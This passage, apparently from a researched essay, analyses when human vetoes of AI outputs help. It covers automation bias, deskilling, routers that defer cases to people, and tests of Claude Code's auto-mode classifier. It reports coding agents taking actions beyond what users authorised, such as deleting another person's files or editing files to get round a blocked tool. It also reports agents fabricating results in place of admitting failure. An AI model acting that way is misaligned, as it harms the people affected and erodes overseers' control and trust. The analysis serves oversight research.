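This second mistake explains how an accurate AI could make some answers worse. Ignoring the overlap can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction, whereas giving new evidence too little weight still moves it in the right direction and so cannot hurt. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, but combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

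The radiologists and the online fact-checkers underused AI for different reasons. In the same kind of model, the fact-checkers gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments used different tasks and AI systems. Still, a high false-veto rate alone does not show whether overseers need to learn more about the AI or about their own limits.

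### Both mistakes in the same people

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers in the radiology experiment, said that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence" (Radiological Society of North America, 2025). An experiment published in November 2026 found both distrust and dependence in the same people.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI gave a recommendation for each recording, and participants had read that it was 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers had set its answers so that its accuracy was 90% in the first 10 recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three sets of 10. In the last set, they also paired each sound with a picture of a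 different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

With the 90% accurate AI, participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the last block, they were right only 58% of the time, worse than people judging without the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when asked directly about changes in the system.

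These scores give a rough idea of the participants' error rates as overseers. In the first block, the AI was wrong about one recording. Participants must have rejected between nearly 10% of the correct recommendations, if nobody caught that error, and about 21%, if everyone did. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so the score of 58% means the same participants caught 58% of the errors and accepted the other 42%.

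The experiment exaggerates some features of a real malfunction. Few systems decline so quickly, and a system that is always wrong about a yes-or-no question is very unusual. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The mismatched pictures make it unclear how much of the last score is due to the wrong recommendations. Participants also had no patient to examine, and almost half reported no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. The comparison with unaided judgment comes from only 24 people.

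Those 24 participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help participants resist wrong recommendations, but in the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups are too small to show that judging first does harm, but it clearly did not protect participants as expected.

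A possible reason is that participants blamed themselves for the disagreements. In the group that judged first, unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but participants' confidence in their unaided judgments fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Blaming themselves was partly reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the physician should believe the AI is right with 89% probability. The best clue to the malfunction was how often they disagreed. This physician would disagree with a 90% accurate AI about 30% of the time, but with an AI that was always wrong about 75% of the time. Noticing the difference requires keeping count across cases, which someone concentrating on the current recording may not do.

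Poor discrimination is enough to explain both kinds of mistake. If the catch rate was 58% throughout, a first-block score of 81% implies a false-veto rate of about 16%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.2 in the bell-curve model from signal detection theory. The table shows what would happen if advice to trust the AI more or less changed only participants' veto threshold.

| Readiness to veto | Good outputs rejected | Wrong outputs caught | Score with a 90% accurate AI | Score with an AI that is always wrong |
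|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 16% | 58% | 81% | 58% |
| After "trust it more" | 5% | 33% | 89% | 33% |
| After "trust it less" | 30% | 75% | 71% | 75% |

Either kind of advice reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. An overseer who knew that the AI had failed could rightly become more suspicious, but few of these participants noticed the failure. Even the best threshold for the first block would have raised the score from the AI's own 90% to only about 90.4%, and it would have let through 89% of the wrong recommendations. Overseers can reduce both kinds of mistake at once only if they have evidence that differs between right and wrong outputs.

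## What happens to the veto as AI becomes more accurate

As an AI's error rate falls, an overseer has to get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones for vetoes to keep helping. That calculation assumes the overseer stays the same, which is unlikely. With a more accurate AI, people see fewer errors, have less reason to check and get less practice at the task. The outputs may also change so that wrong ones look right and good ones look wrong. Researchers have measured some of these effects, mostly in other kinds of work, and inferred the rest.

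### Rare errors are easier to miss

The best-measured effect comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

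When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less ready to report a target but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Few of the studies used targets rarer than 1%, and a capable AI's errors could easily be rarer than that.

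When targets are rare, people can make fewer mistakes overall by reporting them less readily. In the bell-curve model, someone with a d′ of 3 makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold that misses 7% of targets when half the images contain one, and 51% when only one image in 100 does. People in the 2005 experiment missed 30%, which may be fewer than the most accurate threshold would have missed. Their misses still matter because overlooking a weapon does far more harm than opening an innocent bag, just as allowing a command that erases a database does far more harm than vetoing a safe one.

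A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a simulated baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Meehl's exceptions are like the rarest items, since each particular fact almost never turns up. An overseer who has become good at spotting an agent's common mistakes may therefore still miss an unfamiliar one.

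Caruso and colleagues found that people became even less ready to report rare targets when they learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. Overseers often get no such feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they did the opposite and began to put borderline items into a category once its clear members had become rare. A developer who hardly ever sees a dangerous command might similarly start to reject commands that are merely untidy. However, experiments on visual search have not reliably produced this shift.

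Some of the misses come from lapses of attention or effort. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on an experiment with 60 people. Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. Participants who were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers then missed fewer, but they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not significantly change. In another of their experiments, stressing the task's medical importance also reduced misses.

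People who read mammograms with a computer aid are supposed to catch the program's errors. According to *The message matters*, they miss fewer cancers when the program marks the right spot, but when it fails to mark a cancer, they miss it more often than they would without the program. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that this reliance on the marks is particularly strong when they are there from the start, and weaker when they appear after the reader's first decision. A more accurate program can therefore reduce the total number of missed cancers while its users get worse at finding the ones it misses.

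All of this evidence concerns images, and the effect may well differ in size when people check a plan for a false assumption.

### Less effort with a better AI

As an AI makes fewer errors, checking its output becomes less worthwhile, so people have a reason to check less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and randomly gave some of them a better AI than others. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, accepted its recommendation more often, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who presumably had the most knowledge to contribute.

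This is direct evidence that improving an AI can make the combined result worse, but the effect is limited. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and its overseer, who now checks less, catches 20% of the errors instead of 60%. Leaving false vetoes aside, 4% of outputs are uncaught errors both before and after. But if the error rate falls to 2%, no more than 2% can get through, even if the overseer approves everything unread. Reduced effort can therefore cancel a modest improvement in the AI but not a large one, unless the remaining errors are also the most harmful.

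### Loss of skill

An overseer who stops checking may no longer be able to do it well when they start again. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in automated industrial plants. An operator who only watches the controls gradually loses the skill of running the plant by hand, yet has to take over when the automation fails, which is likely to be when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge which of the computer's decisions to reject.

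The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using an AI that points out possible growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 examinations done without the AI and found that the share in which doctors detected at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% after.

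The JAMA essay that Medical Economics describes cites this pattern as an example of deskilling, which means losing a skill by relying on a tool. That is plausible, but the study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The study also measured how well doctors find growths unaided. Doctors who get worse at this will probably get worse at noticing growths the AI overlooks, but the study did not test that.

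*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". According to the paper, people who mostly approve requests grow tired during a session and lose track of what the agent is doing. Over months, they also lose the knowledge they would need to judge its work, and a beginner may never acquire it.

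The evidence they cite varies in relevance. Some is close to the question, such as research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some is more remote, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, whereas the slogan is about people who check AI's work. Tiredness and lost skill also need different remedies. A break may be enough for a tired overseer, but Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people also regularly do the underlying task without AI.

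They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt slowly, but it does not show that they will fail to adapt.

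Companies can also lose skill by not training new people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that juniors made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 but only 9% more recently. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, there will eventually be no senior ones, who are the people companies would most want to hold a veto.

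### Errors that look right

As AI becomes more accurate, some kinds of error usually decline more than others. AI developers fix the mistakes they notice, and automated checks stop others before a person sees them. The errors that still reach the overseer are increasingly the ones that are hard to notice.

Suppose 200 of an agent's 1,000 outputs are wrong. The overseer catches 70% of the 160 obvious errors and 20% of the 40 subtle ones, or 120 errors in total (60%). The developer then eliminates 150 of the obvious errors. The overseer still recognises each type equally well as before, but catches only 7 obvious and 8 subtle errors out of the remaining 50, so the catch rate falls to 30%. If the false-veto rate is 10% and a false veto does as much harm as a missed error, the veto goes from a net gain of 40 correct outputs per 1,000 to a net loss of 80. If the catch rate had stayed at 60%, the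 loss would have been 65.

The numbers are invented, but the experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code fits the pattern because testers and the automated check tended to miss the same commands.

Training may make the problem worse. AI developers commonly train models on people's ratings, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop. If a tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan and the developer counts that approval as a success, training rewards more such plans, whether or not they are sound. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this risk, but they cite evidence for parts of the mechanism. In some studies, people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In others, agents that could not complete a task presented unsupported results or fabricated files instead of reporting the failure.

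The loop depends on the developer treating approval as proof of quality. A developer who checked how approved outputs turned out could train against errors the overseer missed. This check is easier for a program that crashes the next day than for a five-year business plan.

### Good outputs that look wrong

An AI that is better than its overseer will sometimes be right for reasons the overseer does not see. The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the March 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals would hardly ever put one at that stage. One expert commentator called the move very strange, and another at first took it for a mistake, so a commentator with a veto might well have blocked it. AlphaGo went on to win the game, and professionals came to admire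 the move.

The same match also contained strange moves that were bad. In the fourth game, Lee found an unexpected move, and AlphaGo replied with several odd ones and lost. Someone who vetoed every odd-looking move would have blocked these mistakes, but also move 37. To tell these mistakes from move 37, they would have needed to calculate the consequences more accurately than the program did.

A simple calculation suggests why overseers would keep finding good outputs that look wrong. A physician who is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, disagrees with a 90% accurate AI in 30% of cases. The AI is right in three quarters of those disagreements. If the AI is 99% accurate, they still disagree in 25.5% of cases, and the AI is right in 97% of them. The physician sees almost as many apparent AI errors as before, but nearly all of them are the physician's own mistakes.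 An overseer who does not know how much the AI has improved has little reason to stop vetoing these outputs.

Mathematicians can largely solve the problem of recognizing genuine exceptions by having a computer check surprising proofs, but managers have no comparable test for a surprising marketing plan.

### Comparisons of people, AI and both together

If these effects are common, adding a person should help least where the AI is strongest. Experiments broadly support this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone that McLaughlin and Spiess cite, pooled 106 experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Medical Economics reports that the combination did better than people alone where people were more accurate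 than the AI, and significantly worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

The JAMA essay concludes from such results that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, having a physician correct its errors is likely to make care worse. This is a reasonable forecast for an average physician with unrestricted power to overrule the AI, but it goes too far as a general rule about vetoes. In many of the experiments, the person made every decision with the AI as an adviser, so the results include all the small, unjustified departures from its advice that a more selective overseer would not make. The tasks on which AI was stronger may also have differed in other ways from the tasks on which people were stronger.

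The essay also uses chess as an example. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and no unaided person has beaten an unaided computer since 2005. By 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers. This history suggests that a person can contribute for some years after becoming the weaker partner, but not indefinitely. However, the person and the computer have the same information about a chess game. Chess therefore leaves out the main reason to expect a weaker partner to be useful, which is that the person may have information the computer lacks, such as news of a broken leg.

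The gap in diagnostic accuracy between AI and physicians can now be very large. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a simulation in which its diagnostic system asked for information about a patient, ordered tests and revised its diagnosis as the results came in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they might consult in a hospital.

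The study compares the AI with physicians but does not test a veto, because no physician reviewed the AI's diagnoses. Its results still give some indication of how selective a physician with a veto would have to be. Suppose a physician who rejects the AI's diagnosis always substitutes their own, which is right 36% of the time whether or not the AI was right. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis then gains 0.36 correct diagnoses on average, and rejecting a right one loses 0.64. For the veto to help on the hard cases, the physician would have to be almost nine times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. On the emergency cases, four and a half times as likely would be enough.

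The real requirement would be higher if physicians did especially badly on the cases the AI got wrong. It would be lower if reading the AI's reasoning improved their own answers, or if they used the veto to order another test instead of imposing their own diagnosis.

### More output than people can read

Capable agents also produce more work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's staff, finds that AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August 2026. It also estimates how long employees would need just to read a week's output from their agents at 250 words a minute. The table gives these estimates as Hochstein reports them. The last column shows how much an employee could read in ten hours a week.

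| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share readable in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2.4% |

If errors occurred evenly throughout the text, and a person had to read an error to catch it, the last column would be the highest possible catch rate. For an engineer, that would be 2.4%, regardless of skill or attention. The true limit is probably higher, because much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to approve. On the other hand, checking a program takes much longer than reading it.

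A more accurate AI can also make more errors in total if it produces more output. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the number of outputs grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the number of wrong outputs doubles from 50 to 100. The overseer then has to find them among 9,900 correct outputs instead of 950.

The person then becomes the main source of delay. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of their session time waiting for human input. An employer who wants faster work will be tempted to shorten that wait, and the easiest way is to approve requests more quickly. It is also hard to tell from the requests which to read first. An engineer in the study compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

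Anthropic is unusual because it makes the agents and encourages its staff to use them. Its figures show how far the volume of work can outgrow human attention, but probably few other workplaces have reached that point.

### Where people may keep an advantage

Greater accuracy alone does not give an AI facts that nobody has recorded, such as the colleague's need for the old files. A better agent might think to ask, but it would still depend on someone who knows the answer. People's advantage in knowing local facts shrinks mainly when they write more down or give the AI access to more of their records, and both are happening quickly at companies that use agents heavily.

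Human overseers have a less certain advantage in unusual cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) argues that medical AI is least reliable for rare or atypical patients because it learns from populations. For example, programs trained on wrist X-rays from patients of mixed ages can fail on children, whose bones still have growth plates. Medical Economics also mentions a few studies since 2024 in which physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features.

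But a case that is rare for the AI is often rare for the physician too. Toma and Yusupov themselves warn that if AI takes over the routine cases, physicians will be left with only the hardest ones and may lose the expertise to handle them. Overseers have an advantage in a novel case only if they can recognise it and know what to do about it, as an experienced radiologist would with a child's growth plate.

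Complex tasks pose a similar difficulty. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that Claude tended to struggle most on the most complex tasks, which made human oversight more valuable there (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). A higher error rate makes it easier for a veto to help, but the overseer is also likely to find complex outputs harder to judge.

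Lists of an AI's weaknesses also go out of date. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that leading systems still struggled with some seemingly simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. An overseer who relied on an outdated list of such weaknesses could veto good outputs because of a fault that developers had already fixed.

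People's knowledge of their own aims is probably their most lasting advantage over AI. A manager may reject a sound plan for opening a second shop because she would rather keep the business small. The plan is then wrong for her, and she is the best authority on that. But the AI may be better at predicting whether a plan will achieve her aims. If she wants as much profit as possible and rejects the plan because she doubts its sales forecast, the forecast may still be more accurate than her own judgment.

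If people keep these advantages, an overseer could catch a larger share of the errors that remain. The overseer in the earlier example has decisive private information about a tenth of the AI's errors and blocks one good output in 10,000. If 1,000 outputs in 100,000 are wrong, this overseer stops 100 of them. If the other 900 are errors of reasoning and a better AI makes only 100 of these, the total falls to 200. The overseer still stops 100, so the catch rate rises from 10% to 50%. The overseer blocks about 10 good outputs with either AI, so the veto is worth as much as it was with the weaker one.

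This is the reverse of the example in which the developer removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. A real AI could improve in either way, or both at once, so a lower error rate alone is not enough to predict whether the overseer's catch rate will rise or fall.

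## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

If engineers can read only a small share of what their agents produce, the value of their veto depends on which outputs they read. A router is a program that releases some outputs directly and sends the rest to a person. It may be part of the AI or a separate system. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation at Facebook, where an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

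### When to refer a case

The simplest rule comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied how a program can make fewer errors by declining to answer some cases. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed amount c for referring a case to a person, the program should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.1, it refers every case in which its chance of error is above 10%.

A fixed penalty for each referral does not account for cases that are also hard for the person. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed "learning to defer", which includes the person's own errors in the penalty. They imagine a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would refer these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its uncertainty.

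Let p be the probability that the AI's output is wrong, q the probability that the result is still wrong after a person has dealt with it, L the loss from an error and k the cost of the review. The router should refer the case if

pL > qL + k, or equivalently p > q + k/L.

This is the rule for checking financial documents (e > r + k/L), applied to each case separately. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a review costs $20. If the AI has a 10% chance of being wrong and the reviewer has a 5% chance, the case should go to the reviewer. If the reviewer has a 9% chance of being wrong, the AI should decide, because one percentage point of extra accuracy is worth only $10.

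Estimating q is difficult. Mozannar and Sontag train a system on past cases that include the expert's answers, so it learns where the expert tends to be right. The expert may have private information, which the system can't use directly. It could learn that developers are often right to refuse when an agent proposes deleting old files, but not that a colleague needs these particular files next week.

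Mozannar and Sontag also show why it can be a mistake to train the AI first and add the router later. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the AI is too simple to handle both groups. If the AI is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the router, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag expect this specialisation to matter most when data or the AI's capacity is limited, so the gain may be smaller for a very capable system.

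Both papers tested their methods largely on simulated experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) surveys later work that extends the approach to several experts, to experts who were not in the training data, and to language models in healthcare. In the original version, the person decides without the AI's answer. An overseer with a veto usually sees the output first and may anchor on it, so q has to be estimated from people working under those conditions.

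### How routing changes the calculation

Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A router flags 500 outputs for review, including 60 of the wrong ones, so 12% of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 1% overall. If a false veto does as much harm as a missed error, an overseer who reviews every output must be more than 99 times as likely to veto a wrong output as a good one for the vetoes to do more good than harm. If the overseer reviews only the flagged outputs, the required ratio falls to about 7, because there are 440 good outputs to 60 wrong ones.

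The reduction comes from the router flagging 60% of the wrong outputs but only 4.4% of the good ones. The ratio of those rates is 13.5, and 99 divided by 13.5 is about 7.3. The table assumes an overseer who vetoes 60% of the wrong outputs they review and 10% of the good ones. Its last two columns are in units of C, the loss from a false veto, and B is the benefit of a correct one.

| Outputs reviewed | Wrong outputs vetoed | Good outputs vetoed | Net gain if B = C | Net gain if B = 100C |
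|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 60 | 990 | −930 | +5,010 |
| 500 chosen at random | 3 | 50 | −47 | +250 |
| 500 chosen by the router | 36 | 44 | −8 | +3,556 |

When the harms are equal, the router removes almost all of the loss, and the overseer would break even by cutting the false-veto rate from 10% to about 8%. When errors are very harmful, reviewing everything still prevents the most harm, but the router keeps 71% of the gain with 5% of the reviews. The overseer can also spend 20 times as long on each output, which the table doesn't account for.

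The calculation assumes that the overseer is equally good at judging flagged and unflagged outputs. But the good outputs that a router flags are likely to be odd, and the overseer may find them odd too. If this doubled the false-veto rate to 20%, the overseer would block 88 good outputs to stop 36 wrong ones. On the other hand, research on visual search suggests that people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common.

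The other 40 errors take effect without anyone seeing them. However skilled the overseer, the catch rate for the whole system cannot exceed 60%.

### How auto mode routes a coding agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did, is a router in wide use. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the order in which it makes decisions:

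1. It applies any rules that the user or their organisation has written to allow an action, forbid it, or require a person's approval.
2. It lets through most actions that only read data or edit files in the working directory.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the action.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a notice and looks for another way to do the task.

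The user usually has to decide only when a rule requires it, or when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. A few tools always need the user's approval.

The classifier has two stages. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, a quick first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions and reduced false blocks to 0.4%, but the share of real overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. If a person replaced the second stage, they would review about 850 of every 10,000 ordinary actions, which would bring back the constant interruptions that auto mode is meant to avoid.

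This arrangement uses the person mainly to correct false blocks. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the developer's systems. The developer can supply it, for instance by confirming that a server is only for testing. But if the classifier wrongly allows an action that none of the developer's own rules cover, the developer is not asked to approve it and has no chance to veto it.

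*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with the 17% that Anthropic had measured in real use.

### Errors that a router cannot flag

An AI's own confidence is a poor way to find genuine exceptions, because the AI has not accounted for the fact that makes it wrong. The equation that predicts whether Professor X will go to the cinema gives him the same score whether or not his leg is broken. A router that chooses cases for human review using the same data would treat him like everyone else with that score. To single out his case, it would need some sign of the injury.

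*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) shows how often this can happen with coding agents. The researchers ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the AmPermBench requests. In one request, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request does not mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the automated check approved the deletion.

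The checks wrongly approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They did not block these actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so the test found no clear evidence that the checks distinguish between the two. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

Replacing the checking model with a stronger one left misses roughly unchanged in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage of the check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

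Adding one sentence to each request, stating what the agent could modify, helped much more. When the checks were rerun on the same actions, misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell too. The agents also changed their behavior, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the added sentence.

This is strong evidence that missing information caused most of the errors, but the improvement would probably be smaller in practice. Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they contained every restriction that mattered. A real user would forget some, and the benchmark may leave out more information than ordinary requests do. Still, the result suggests that overseers can sometimes use their private information better by stating it before the work begins than by waiting until a router prompts them.

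### Choosing by stakes

A router can also select outputs by how much damage an error would do. Selecting the outputs most likely to be wrong lowers the number of good outputs per error, (1 − e)/e, and selecting the highest-stakes outputs lowers the relative harm of a false veto, C/B. Either change makes it easier for the overseer's vetoes to help.

For example, the developer's five-minute check, which lowers the share of wrong commands from 1% to 0.4%, was worthwhile when an error took 40 hours to repair. If it takes only half an hour to repair an error, k/L is about 17%, and the developer should let the command run. Reversibility matters because an action that is easy to undo has a small L.

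The main advantage of routing outputs by their stakes is that nobody needs to know where the AI is weak. If every deletion of a live database goes to a person, that includes any deletion the AI misclassifies as safe. The overseer then has to find rare errors among many good outputs, which may be tedious, but each error caught is very valuable.

However, an output's stakes are not always visible. Auto mode lets through edits to project files partly because developers can review and undo them. Ji and colleagues found that such edits made up about 37% of the actions that changed anything in their test. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing files, and the classifier never checked those edits.

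A harmless-looking command can also have serious effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular program. Auto mode allowed the command, which the user had requested, but the program also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a requested database update also deleted three tables. The paper's alternative first runs the command in an isolated copy of the system and gives the automated approver a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify a block. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update.

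Low stakes should not excuse a lack of permission. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the Codex check rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them. In nearly all of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. But a colleague whose files are deleted may still object, even if a backup exists.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

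An agent that takes 40 steps can ask for approval 40 times or present one plan for approval. Claude Code has a mode that prevents edits until the user approves a plan, and its users reject plans far more often than single commands. A plan is also closer to what users know best, which is what they want done. For example, a manager who does not want a second shop can reject the idea before an agent spends a week preparing to open one.

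An agent can still take a wrong step after a person approves its plan. "Delete the old experiment files for these tickets" sounds reasonable, and the mistake appears only when the agent selects a colleague's files. Plan review is therefore more useful when the plan includes limits, such as whose files the agent may delete. An automated check can then compare each step with those limits, and the person needs to return only if a step would exceed them.

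### Listed reasons and stop items

Another approach limits the grounds for an override. Many lenders that use credit scores do this. A loan officer who wants to refuse an applicant with a passing score, or accept one with a failing score, must give a reason the lender recognises, such as a recent job loss that the score does not yet reflect.

The idea of a listed reason goes back to the "stop items" in Meehl's 1957 article, which turn known exceptions into rules. When a stop item is present, the user sets the formula aside, whatever it predicts. If the sociologist listed "immobile in a cast" as a stop item, an assistant with no training could correctly ignore the equation for Professor X, but would not be allowed to ignore it just because the professor seemed tired.

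Such a list can greatly reduce false vetoes because it rules out vetoes based on vague suspicion. When 1% of outputs were wrong and a false veto did as much harm as a missed error, the overseer with a 10% false-veto rate did far more harm than good, while the one who vetoed almost only on decisive private information achieved a small gain. A list that moved overseers from the first overseer's behavior to the second's would be worthwhile even though it let through many more errors.

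However, a list can contain only exceptions that someone has foreseen, and Meehl's example matters because there are so many different rare facts. Nobody would have listed "a colleague needs these files for an audit". An organisation can add a category for other reasons, but if people can use it without evidence, they can again override any output. A reasonable compromise is to require a specific fact that someone else could check, which would allow an override because of the audit but not because of a feeling that the command looks wrong.

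A rule can catch an exception that recurs, so a person doesn't have to notice it each time. Claude Code users can write a rule that requires their approval for every attempt to publish code, or one that forbids publishing it. They can also state a limit in conversation, such as not to deploy anything before a review, and the classifier will block actions that break it. But this limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

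### Giving recommendations only where people err

The person can also decide by default, with the AI offering advice only where it is likely to help. McLaughlin and Spiess used a hiring game to test advice designed around people's weaknesses. Each of the 1,083 participants made 25 decisions. Whether an applicant was good depended on both the job they wanted and their personality type. Participants knew which job the applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the personality type.

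Participants without advice were right 69.5% of the time. Advice from an algorithm that made the best prediction for each personality type raised this to 76.2%, about what the algorithm could achieve alone. Applicants for engineering jobs were always good, and participants could judge them without help, so another version ignored them and was designed to give the best advice on everyone else. With this version, participants were right 81.6% of the time. Its advice was sometimes wrong for engineers, but participants often correctly overrode it.

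This version still gave a recommendation for every applicant. Two other versions gave no recommendation for some personality types and reached 78.8% and 80.1%. All three did better than the purely predictive algorithm. The experiment therefore supports designing advice for cases where people are unsure, but it does not show that withholding advice is better than giving it.

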